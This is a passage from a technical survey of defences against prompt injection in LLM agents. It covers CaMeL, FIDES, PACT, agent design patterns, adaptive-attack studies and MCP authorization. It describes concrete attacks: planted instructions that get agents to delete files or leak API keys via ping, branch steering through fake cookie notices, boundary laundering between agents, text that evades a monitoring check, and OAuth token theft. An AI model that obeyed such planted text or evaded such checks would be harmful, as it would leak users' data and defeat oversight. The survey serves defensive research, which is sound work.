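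In the example about Bob, a strict capability design could let the user pick Bob from an address book through a powerbox, giving the plan a capability to send to Bob and no one else. The planted address would then be harmless, because no tool would accept it. But if Bob's address appears only in the notes, someone still has to turn an untrusted string into a capability to email it, and the user faces the same approval question as in CaMeL. That capability also wouldn't stop a planted document name from selecting the salary file if the plan can fetch any document. CaMeL's reader labels do stop that, provided the salary file's label is correct.

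### What the fixed plan guarantees

Miller's doubt about hard guarantees needs separate answers for CaMeL's two promises, one about which tools run and the other about the data those tools receive.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the first promise as control-flow integrity. Let u be the user's request and d the trusted descriptions of the tools. The privileged model uses only these to write a program, P. During the run, the tools return results r₁, r₂ and so on, and the next tool call is always

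next call = P(r₁, …, rₙ), where P depends only on u and d.

Untrusted results can determine which of P's existing branches runs, but they can't add a branch. CaMeL guarantees this limit even if the quarantined model obeys every planted instruction it reads.

Garby and colleagues estimated how much of the protection on AgentDojo comes from the fixed plan alone. In 97 of the banking setting's 144 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attack requires a tool call or file read that would not normally appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an attacker cannot trigger a payment if the user asked for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains the steps the attacker needs, so protection depends on labels and policies.

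The guarantee limits an attacker only as much as the plan does, however. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of the team's trials with the policies switched off, the privileged model wrote a loop with a case for each tool, and the file's text determined which tool ran. The attacks succeeded without breaking any control-flow rule, because the plan included every call. These trials support Miller's argument about fallible programmers, since a model that had read nothing hostile still wrote a program that gave an attacker control of the tools.

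The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with CaMeL, adapted the design to such agents. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it must write branches in advance for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. Many plans include a step to dismiss any cookie notice. In an attack the researchers call branch steering, an attacker can make an advertisement look like such a notice, so that the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site.

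Policies help little there. A policy can check the recipient and contents of a call to `send_email`, but a click's screen coordinates don't show whether it will close a window or delete a file. The team therefore ran its tests without policies and tried other checks, such as comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code. Attackers could defeat that check by putting the fake notice in the code too. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the design retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

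### When one agent instructs another

Control-flow integrity can also fail when several agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents built on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator that took the user's request, an agent that queried a database, and an agent that sent messages. The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The attacker had planted a request in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

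The first two agents followed their plans and treated the database's contents as data. But the orchestrator then put the summary inside an instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the planted text and planned an extra step, and the summary went to the attacker as well as to Julie.

The team calls this boundary laundering and argues that it is hard to avoid. If an agent can read an untrusted result and include it in an instruction to another agent, the second agent's plan depends on untrusted data. If only the subordinate agent can read untrusted results, its superior can still receive one and include it in the next instruction to that subordinate. The team proves that if agents can pass on results freely, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool violates control-flow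 integrity for some request.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, applies Willison's separation again at each boundary between agents. One agent sends another an instruction and a separate set of named values. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the instruction and the names but not the values, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The team tested this without data-flow policies on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each combination of model and arrangement.

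| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The low figures for the newer models without CaMeL don't show that they are safe, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attackers in a large competition found successful attacks on every leading model tested.

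### Leaks through choices and retries

CaMeL's promise about data is weaker than its promise about tool calls. Suppose that a bank balance is secret. If a plan sends an email only when the balance exceeds some threshold, the email's arrival reveals something about the balance, whatever the message contains. CaMeL catches the direct version of this, because it marks a tool call as secret if the call depends on a secret condition. Garby and colleagues found a longer version that it misses, based on an example from the 1970s. In outline:

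```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:  tmp = False
if tmp:                  rich = False
if rich:                 send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets `tmp` to false, and the interpreter marks `tmp` as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and public, and the last line sends the email. If the balance is below the threshold, the third line does nothing, and `tmp` stays true and public. The fourth line then sets `rich` to false, and no email goes out. In both cases `rich` reveals the secret while carrying a public label, because an interpreter that labels values only when the program changes them can't label a change that the program skipped. Peters-Gill and colleagues confirmed that their extension inherits this flaw.

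CaMeL can also leak secrets when it retries a failed plan. Ordinary Python code outside the interpreter gets a new plan from the privileged model and runs it. Whether a policy blocked the earlier plan can depend on a secret, so each failure may reveal one bit of it. Most information-flow systems allow a leak of one such bit per run. But CaMeL does not track labels from one attempt to the next, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors its error messages to limit the leak, but without a formal guarantee.

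The CaMeL paper itself had reported related problems. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists two leaks that the CaMeL paper demonstrates, one through indirect dependencies and the other through errors that an attacker can trigger. The CaMeL paper also discusses a timing leak, which its implementation mitigates, and concludes that the system is vulnerable to such side channels.

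How serious these leaks are depends on who writes the plan. An attacker who controls an email can't insert the five lines above, because the privileged model never reads the email. Only a careless or compromised privileged model would write them, and CaMeL's threat model assumes that this model is trustworthy. Miller's description was therefore accurate for data. CaMeL protects data well against a planner that makes ordinary mistakes, but it offers no hard guarantee against a malicious one. His objection doesn't undermine the separate guarantee that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan.

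Garby and colleagues also showed that the stronger guarantee is possible. They wrote a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its programs can't leak labelled data through the branches they take, apart from what a program reveals by failing to finish. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and the CaMeL paper names formal proof as a crucial direction for later work.

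### The cost in finished tasks

Miller's remaining prediction was that a sound checker would reject too much correct code. The CaMeL paper's headline results looked encouraging on this point. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports CaMeL's cost in tokens, the pieces of text that model providers charge for. With a 2024 version of GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence. CaMeL was the most expensive of the defences compared.

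Later tests found larger losses, especially with strict policies. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policies off, it completed 67% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. Turning the policies on lowered completion to 37.5% for both models. No attack succeeded in any completed run with the policies on, whereas a few had succeeded with them off.

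The fixed plan itself also lowers task success. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies and found that putting it in each agent reduced success on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. When a CaMeL agent finds something unexpected, it can't call another tool as an ordinary agent can, unless it wrote a branch for that in advance. In some runs an agent asked for data that wasn't available, received figures for a different period or machine, and carried on as if they were what it had asked for.

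AgentDojo understates this problem. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They built 60 tasks that all require this, in shopping, software development and daily life. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. CaMeL's task completion dropped severely on them, as did that of other defences that rely on an initial plan. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) found a similar trade-off using newly written attacks on a recent model. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5% against 17.5% with no defence, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove planted instructions, let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks.

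These figures support Miller, but Garby and colleagues' own agent applies full information-flow control at all times and still completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL without policies. It does so partly through an explicit `endorse` operation, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. Without this operation, the success rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%, because some tasks require the agent to pay a bill described in an untrusted file.

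Endorsement also let through the only two successful attacks in 1,296 runs. In both, the attacker had replaced the bill with a false payment request. A real bill and a false one in the same file would carry the same label, so the system must either refuse both or trust something else to judge them.

Zhou and colleagues partly tested Miller's suggestion that the code's author could learn to satisfy the checker. When their system rejects a program, it returns the error to the model, which tries again. Garby and colleagues report that, even with these retries, turning on the system's policies reduced the number of AgentDojo Slack tasks it completed from 15 of 21 to eight, and that CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. Many of those tasks require sending data somewhere that no secure policy would allow, so better code could not have completed them.

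### Writing the policies and approving the exceptions

The CaMeL paper also acknowledges that users must specify and maintain the policies, and that they may experience the approval fatigue Willison had warned of in 2023. Willison was uneasy about asking users to think about policies at all. After two decades of work on application security, he still had trouble with the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He also pointed out that the security researcher Troy Hunt had fallen for a phishing message a month earlier while jet-lagged.

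A policy that examines one call at a time can't express every rule an organisation might want. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires an agent to close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. No single tool call breaks that rule. Another rule might forbid the agent to disconnect a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL can enforce this, but it detects the missing approval only when the plan reaches that step, after all the earlier steps have run. CaMeLoT instead converts the plan into a model of its possible runs and checks the rules before calling any tools. If a check fails, the privileged model gets an explanation and can repair the plan. The conversion simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans, a small example of the imprecision that Miller described.

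In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue that the usual tests exaggerate the burden of label-based defences. These tests count a task as failed if it needs human approval, but the undefended agent used for comparison may do anything without asking. Real products are more cautious. GitHub Copilot, for example, asks programmers to approve every tool call that does more than read. On AgentDojo, even a simple labelling system needed up to a third fewer approvals than an agent that asks about every consequential action, without completing fewer tasks.

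That comparison assumes the user decides correctly each time. In the Bob example, CaMeL may prompt the user to approve sending the budget to an address it found in the meeting notes. A user who doesn't know Bob's address by heart would probably check it against the same notes, where the attacker planted the false one.

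## 2025 and 2026: limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted data

Approval prompts protect users only if users can tell a genuine request from a planted one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (June 2025), by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions, proposes a rule that doesn't rely on that judgement. Once an agent has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings, such as leaking or deleting a file. The rule also covers the agent's answers, since these can leak data through links or manipulate the agent's later behaviour.

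A capability normally stays in force until someone revokes it. When an agent is restricted after reading untrusted data, its permissions depend on what it has read, much as ADEPT raised a file's secrecy mark with each new input. The harness can withdraw tools when the agent opens a stranger's email, or it can divide the work so that the agent with the tools never opens the email.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They therefore describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs, including Willison's two-model design and CaMeL's approach.

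| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
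| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads | Change the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before reading any data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Change the query, if it was in the request |

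### Map-reduce in full

Map-reduce takes its name from a method of distributed computing in which many machines each process one piece of data and a final step combines the results. Suppose the user wants an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. An ordinary agent reads all the files into one context, so an instruction planted in one file could make it collect other files and email them to an attacker. With map-reduce, the work looks roughly like this, with invented function names:

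```
matches = []
for file in folder:
    answer = ask_isolated("Is this an invoice from this month?", file, type=Bool)
    if answer:  matches.add(file)
send_email(to=accounting, attachments=matches)
```

Each file goes to a fresh copy of the model, which has no tools and sees no other file. The harness accepts only "true" or "false" as an answer. If a planted instruction takes over a copy, it can only make that copy return the wrong answer, so that accounting receives a file that isn't an invoice. The attacker could do the same by submitting a fake invoice.

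In the paper's version, another model writes and sends the final email. That model must not read the files and probably should not see their names, since a stranger may have chosen those too.

The paper's ten case studies also show the patterns' limits. A file assistant that commits in advance to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them, could still move sensitive files to a public network drive. A coding agent is safest if it sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters, but it then loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. The case studies are worked designs, and the paper does not measure how many attacks they stop or how many tasks they prevent agents from completing.

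### FIDES and its labels

A month earlier, Microsoft researchers had published a system that enforces a similar rule automatically. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. As in f-secure, combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If i stands for integrity and R for the set of readers, then

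(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂), where T ⊔ U = U.

For example, suppose Dana asks an agent to summarise a budget file together with an email from Cal, an outside supplier.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget file | T | Dana, Ana, Ben |
| Cal's email | U | Dana, Ben, Cal |
| Summary of both | U | Dana, Ben |

Before each tool call, FIDES checks these labels against a policy. One basic rule lets data go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The agent can send the summary to Ben, but not to Ana, who isn't allowed to read the email, or to Cal, who isn't allowed to read the budget. The other lets a consequential action go ahead only if the model generated the call in a trusted context. An agent that has read Cal's email can't make a payment or change a password.

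The team combined these rules differently for different tools. Payments required a trusted decision. Sending an email had to satisfy only one of the rules, since a user may deliberately send a private file to someone new. Adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both.

Under the rules alone, an agent would lose many of its permissions as soon as it read one stranger's email. FIDES therefore hides data in variables, as Willison's design does, but only when a value would make the context's label more restrictive. The planning model might see when an email arrived but only a variable name in place of its body. It can use the variable without reading its contents, as Willison's privileged model does, or read them and become more restricted. Unlike CaMeL, which fixes its program before any data arrives, FIDES chooses each step as it runs.

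FIDES also builds Willison's exception for fixed categories into its labels, which can record that a value must be either "true" or "false". If the user asks for a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, a policy may let the planner act on the quarantined model's true-or-false answer about whether an email does so. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the guests, which go to the calendar tool without the planner reading them.

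### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, after the team removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. With policies, no attack succeeded against either agent. The policies therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables let the agent complete more tasks while following them. The table gives the share of tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1 completed when they were not under attack.

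| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent only in the travel setting, where the policies allow many tools to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks.

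A better model would probably not help much with the banking and Slack tasks. The team classified nine of the 16 banking tasks (56%) and 12 of the 21 Slack tasks (57%) as ones an agent can plan without reading untrusted text, and FIDES completed about the same shares. Many of the other tasks ask the agent to read something and let the content determine its next action, which the rule is meant to prevent.

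The security result for FIDES assumes accurate labels. The team marked a field as untrusted whenever AgentDojo planted an attack in it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly, which no one can achieve with a real mailbox. Like CaMeL, FIDES does not stop leaks through the choice or order of tool calls.

Another gap in the tested policy was that, for consequential actions, it checked whether the decision to call a tool was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments. It would therefore not have stopped the planted address in the CaMeL example, which would reach the email tool in a hidden variable. FIDES can also require a trusted recipient, and the paper gives this rule as an example, but the AgentDojo tests did not use it.

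Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES in 2026, is designed to interrupt the user less often. Its planner is told about the labels and policies, and can ask the user to endorse an untrusted text before opening it. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced interventions by up to a factor of 1.9. But an endorsement covers the whole email, so the user has to notice if an attacker has added an eleventh item.

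### PACT and the origin of each argument

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a monitor that checks each argument of a tool call separately. The name stands for "Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts", though the contracts grant nothing and are not capabilities in the strict sense. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a website and email the summary to the user's boss. The website has to determine the body of the email, but it should not influence who receives it.

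A PACT contract gives each argument one of six roles. A "target" is a destination such as a recipient, web address or file path, and "content" is text that the tool merely carries. The other roles cover commands, credentials, the selection of an object, and settings that change a tool's behaviour. Each role requires a minimum level of trust. From highest to lowest, the levels are trusted constants, the user's words, tool outputs and external data. If a value has several sources, PACT remembers all of them and gives it the lowest of their trust levels:

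sources = O₁ ∪ O₂, trust = min(τ₁, τ₂)

For the request about the website, the check works as follows.

| Argument | Role | Lowest trust accepted | Honest website | Website with a planted address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Content | External | External, allowed | External, allowed |
| Recipient | Target | User | User, allowed | External, blocked |

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule in 17 scenarios of their own, supplying the correct origin of every value. PACT allowed every harmless action and blocked every attack. In a related test, removing the roles reduced the share of harmless work completed from 100% to 40%, and discarding origins from earlier steps reduced the share of attacks blocked from 100% to 80%. Both parts of the design were therefore necessary in situations built to exercise them.

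In real use, PACT must infer the roles and origins. It drafts contracts from the tools' descriptions and traces each value by matching text and applying rules of thumb, with a language model as a fallback. On 20 real MCP tools, it identified 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins correctly. The check is deterministic, but it relies on these inferences. When an origin is uncertain, PACT assumes the less trusted one, which is safer but blocks more legitimate work.

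With the three strongest of five models, PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks on AgentDojo, and CaMeL completed 28.9% to 30.9%. No attack succeeded against either. The security score is less informative than it looks, because the same models with no defence already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacker goals, so PACT stopped only one to three more.

The paper also says that FIDES and CaMeL judge only whole tool calls, though both can apply rules to single arguments. The version of FIDES in the paper's AgentDojo tests let some attacks through, while FIDES with its policies on had stopped every attack in Microsoft's own tests, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES.

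Like CaMeL's test for trusted recipients, PACT would block Bob's real address along with the planted one. PACT checks the arguments of a tool call, so it would not stop an agent that planted text has persuaded to call a tool with no arguments, such as one that empties the trash. Its developers exclude such attacks from their guarantee. FIDES would block the call because the decision to make it came from an untrusted context.

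### Two simpler rules

Labels and contracts are for developers who control the harness. Many people connect ready-made tools through MCP and can't change how the application handles data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives them a rule they can apply by looking at a list of tools. They should avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world, because an agent with all three can leak the data. GitHub's official MCP server combined all three. An attacker could post an instruction in a public discussion that led the agent to read a private repository and publish what it found in a proposed code change.

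The trifecta rule doesn't cover damage that doesn't involve a leak. In one successful attack from later research, a planted calendar note claimed that company policy required deleting a certain file from the cloud drive. An agent with no means of outside communication could still delete the file. The rule can also be too strict. It would forbid Dana's agent altogether, although under FIDES that agent could email the summary to Ben but not to anyone who shouldn't see it.

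Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harm. Within one session, an agent working unsupervised may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have human approval or some other reliable check. It can also switch between combinations during a session. For example, it could research something on the open internet, and the harness could then revoke its capability to communicate before granting it the capability to access internal systems.

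Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as safe. Willison (2025) objected in his blog series *Prompt injection* that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

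In one of Meta's examples, an email assistant may read both strangers' messages and the user's private inbox if it can send new emails only to trusted recipients. But a stranger's message could make the assistant ask a trusted colleague to approve a payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had warned about this and wrote that mail within an organisation still needs review. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the assistant has no permission to make payments but has some authority over them.

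### The case against relying on detection

FIDES, the design patterns and the trifecta all appeared before the strongest evidence for their approach, which came in October 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve defences that try to make a model resist attacks or to detect them (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They argued that earlier tests were too easy because they mostly reused fixed lists of attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence behaves and keeps revising the attack. They automated this process by generating candidate texts, scoring their effects, and using the scores to produce better ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

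| Approach | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks, repeats or reinforces the trusted instructions | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | Has a separate model look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
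| Hidden checks | Runs a secret test that should reveal a manipulated model | Data Sentinel: about 80%; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, including 2% for MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the team used each defence's own kind of test, and RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed to stop users from misusing a model rather than to stop strangers' instructions. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

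The file-deletion note mentioned above came from these tests and got past the Protect AI detector. It contained no obvious sign of an attack and read like an ordinary office rule. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block many legitimate messages. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the data. To get around this, the attackers wrote text that told the model to behave well if it was only summarising.

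The rates show that a working attack nearly always exists and that existing methods can find it. They don't predict how often an attack emailed by a stranger would succeed, because the team gave itself ample computing power and its attacks on the filters used the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger would rarely see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers. Willison was more pessimistic than they were about reliable defences and called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available. None of the twelve defences controlled information flow as FIDES and CaMeL do, so the study isn't evidence for or against those systems' guarantees.

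In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. They recommend treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, enforcing every restriction from outside it.

Outside enforcement still requires someone to decide which actions are consequential, and the group's review of eleven real attacks shows how easily they can misjudge this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran `ping`, a command that tests a network connection, without asking. A prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret API keys and include them in the address it pinged. When the computer tried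 to look up that address, it sent the keys to the attacker's server. The attacker could then use the developer's accounts without the agent.

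## 2025 and 2026: credentials for agents and the problem of delegation

The keys that leaked through `ping` were bearer tokens, secret strings that give access to whoever presents them. Many agents use MCP to reach services that require such credentials. In March 2025, MCP's maintainers added common rules for issuing and checking tokens, which Model Context Protocol (2025) calls a "comprehensive authorization framework". The maintainers based it on OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets users authorize one application to act on another service without sharing a password.

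Later revisions made tokens harder to steal or misdirect. They did much less to address planted text that misleads an agent holding a valid token, or the question of how an agent should pass part of its access to another agent. Capability designers have worked on that question for decades.

### How an MCP application gets a token

Four parties take part. The user owns the data. The client is the ordinary software of the AI application, and belongs to the harness. The MCP server offers the tools, and the authorization server asks the user for consent and issues tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the first version of the rules, describes these steps:

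1. The client calls the MCP server without a token, and the server refuses.
2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server, where the user logs in and approves.
3. The browser brings a code back to the client.
4. The client trades the code for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request.

A thief might intercept the code at step 3. To prevent the thief from using it, the client makes up a secret before step 2 and sends only a hash of it, a scrambled form that nobody can practically reverse. At step 4 the client reveals the secret, which the thief doesn't have. This OAuth precaution is called PKCE, and MCP has required it from the start.

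A token can permit much less than a password because it carries scopes, short names for kinds of access such as `files:read`. But a scope rarely identifies one file, so the agent still sends the file's name as a separate string, and the confused deputy problem Hardy described can occur.

The rules are also optional. For MCP servers that run on the user's computer as local programs, the specification recommends taking credentials from the program's environment instead of using OAuth.

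### Tokens for one server

The March 2025 rules didn't require a token to specify which MCP server it was for. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* describes an attack that exploits this gap. A user searches for a travel service and finds an address that differs from the real one by one similar-looking letter. The false server at that address copies the real server's public description, including the location of its authorization server. The user sees a genuine login page and approves access. The client then sends the token to the false server, which uses it to read the user's data on the real one.

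In June 2025 the maintainers required clients to follow RFC 8707, an existing OAuth standard, to stop malicious servers from obtaining usable tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). When a client requests a token, it now includes the address of the server it is connecting to, and the authorization server writes that address into the token. In the travel example, the token would carry the false server's address, so the real server would reject it. But den.dev called the protection "best-effort" at the time, because an authorization server that didn't support RFC 8707 would ignore the address and issue a token anyway.

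The June rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) also forbid "token passthrough", in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service. That service might treat the token as already checked by the MCP server, and could attribute the request to the wrong party in its logs. An MCP server that needs another service must now get a separate token from that service's authorization server.

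### A confused deputy between two login pages

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses Hardy's term "confused deputy" for an attack on proxy servers, which are MCP servers that offer access to someone else's service. For example, many AI applications might register with a proxy that offers tools for an online calendar, but the proxy uses a single identity at the calendar company for all of them.

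1. Dana connects a legitimate application and approves the proxy on the calendar company's login page. The company stores a cookie in Dana's browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new application with the proxy and gives the attacker's own website as the return address.
3. Dana clicks a link from the attacker, which starts a login for the new application.
4. The calendar company finds the cookie, skips the consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
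5. The proxy issues its own code and sends it to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker trades that code for a token and uses the calendar as Dana.

The proxy serves several applications under one identity, much as Tymshare's compiler used one licence for its staff's files and its customers' output. Under MCP's remedy, the proxy records which applications each user has approved and shows its own consent page before it contacts the calendar company. The page must name the application, the access it requests and the return address. This closes the route in step 4, but the proxy still uses one identity for all its applications, and Dana must notice if the application on the page is unfamiliar.

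### The revision of 28 July 2026

By the next large revision, MCP's software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A single client now commonly deals with many servers, which Model Context Protocol (2026) gives as the reason for a new check against "mix-up" attacks. In these attacks, an attacker who controls one of the client's authorization servers tricks the client into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the attacker PKCE's secret along with the code.

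Under the July rules, before the client opens the browser, it records which authorization server should reply. If the reply includes the sender's name, the client must compare it with the recorded one and stop if they differ. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends that authorization servers include their names. If a server omits its name and hasn't announced that it supports the feature, the client continues. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

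Since November 2025, a client has been able to start with a few scopes and ask for more when a server refuses a request, a change that Model Context Protocol (2025) lists as "incremental scope consent". Under the July text, the client should then request every scope it had requested before plus the new one. An agent that starts with `files:read` and later adds `files:write` to save a report therefore holds both for as long as the token or its renewals last, even when it opens a stranger's document. FIDES, by contrast, reduces what an agent may do once it has read untrusted data.

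A similar difficulty arises at the start, because the client asks for every scope on the server's published list if the server doesn't specify which ones a request needs. The Model Context Protocol defends this because a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes matter, while the user and the authorization server can narrow the list during consent. It also lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake and warns that users abandon consent pages with too many entries.

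Another July change introduced handles that look like capabilities. MCP no longer keeps a session between client and server, so a server that needs to remember a shopping basket creates a handle, such as a `basket_id`, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument in later calls. The maintainers like this because the model can combine handles from different tools and pass them from one step to the next. But a server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of anything. It should store the basket under both the user's identity and the handle, and reject the handle if another user presents it.

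The handle therefore identifies the basket, while the right to use it comes from the user's account. Tyler Close of Hewlett-Packard had taken a different approach in *Web-key*, where an https address itself represents a permission. MCP's choice has a practical justification, since a handle passes through the model's context, where planted text might get the model to reveal it. But the handle can't serve as a grant to a sub-agent with its own identity, and it doesn't stop an agent from confusing two baskets that belong to the same user.

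### When a valid token reaches a misled agent

| Attack | MCP's rule against it | Since | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief intercepts a login code | PKCE | March 2025 | A client that sends its secret to the wrong server |
| A false server collects a token for a real one | Tokens carry the address of one server | June 2025 | Authorization servers that ignore the address |
| A server forwards a client's token | Ban on passthrough | June 2025 | Servers that break the rule |
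| An attacker's application reuses a user's consent at a proxy | Separate consent for each application | June 2025 | Users who approve without reading |
| A client sends a code to the wrong authorization server | The client checks the sender's name | July 2026 | Authorization servers that omit their names |
| Planted text misleads an agent with a valid token | None beyond limited scopes | | Anything the scopes allow |

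OAuth's rules can all work as intended and still let the email agent send a bank statement to a stranger whose message asks for it. The agent's token comes from the right authorization server, carries the mail server's address and includes the scope for sending mail.

Scopes can still prevent the theft if the harness requests only `mail:read` for a task that only involves reading. The July text also lets a server choose the required scope based on a call's arguments. A mail server could require a special scope for messages to addresses outside the company, which would lead the client to ask the user. But after the user approved one such message, the client would normally keep that scope and could send the next one without asking.

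### Company approval in place of personal consent

InfoQ (2026) reports that MCP users regard repeated authorization prompts as a major problem in large organisations. Model Context Protocol's official extension, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, moves the authorization decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees log in. The client first presents proof of the employee's login to the identity provider, which checks company policy and returns a grant called an ID-JAG. The client then gives the ID-JAG to the MCP server's authorization server and receives an access token.

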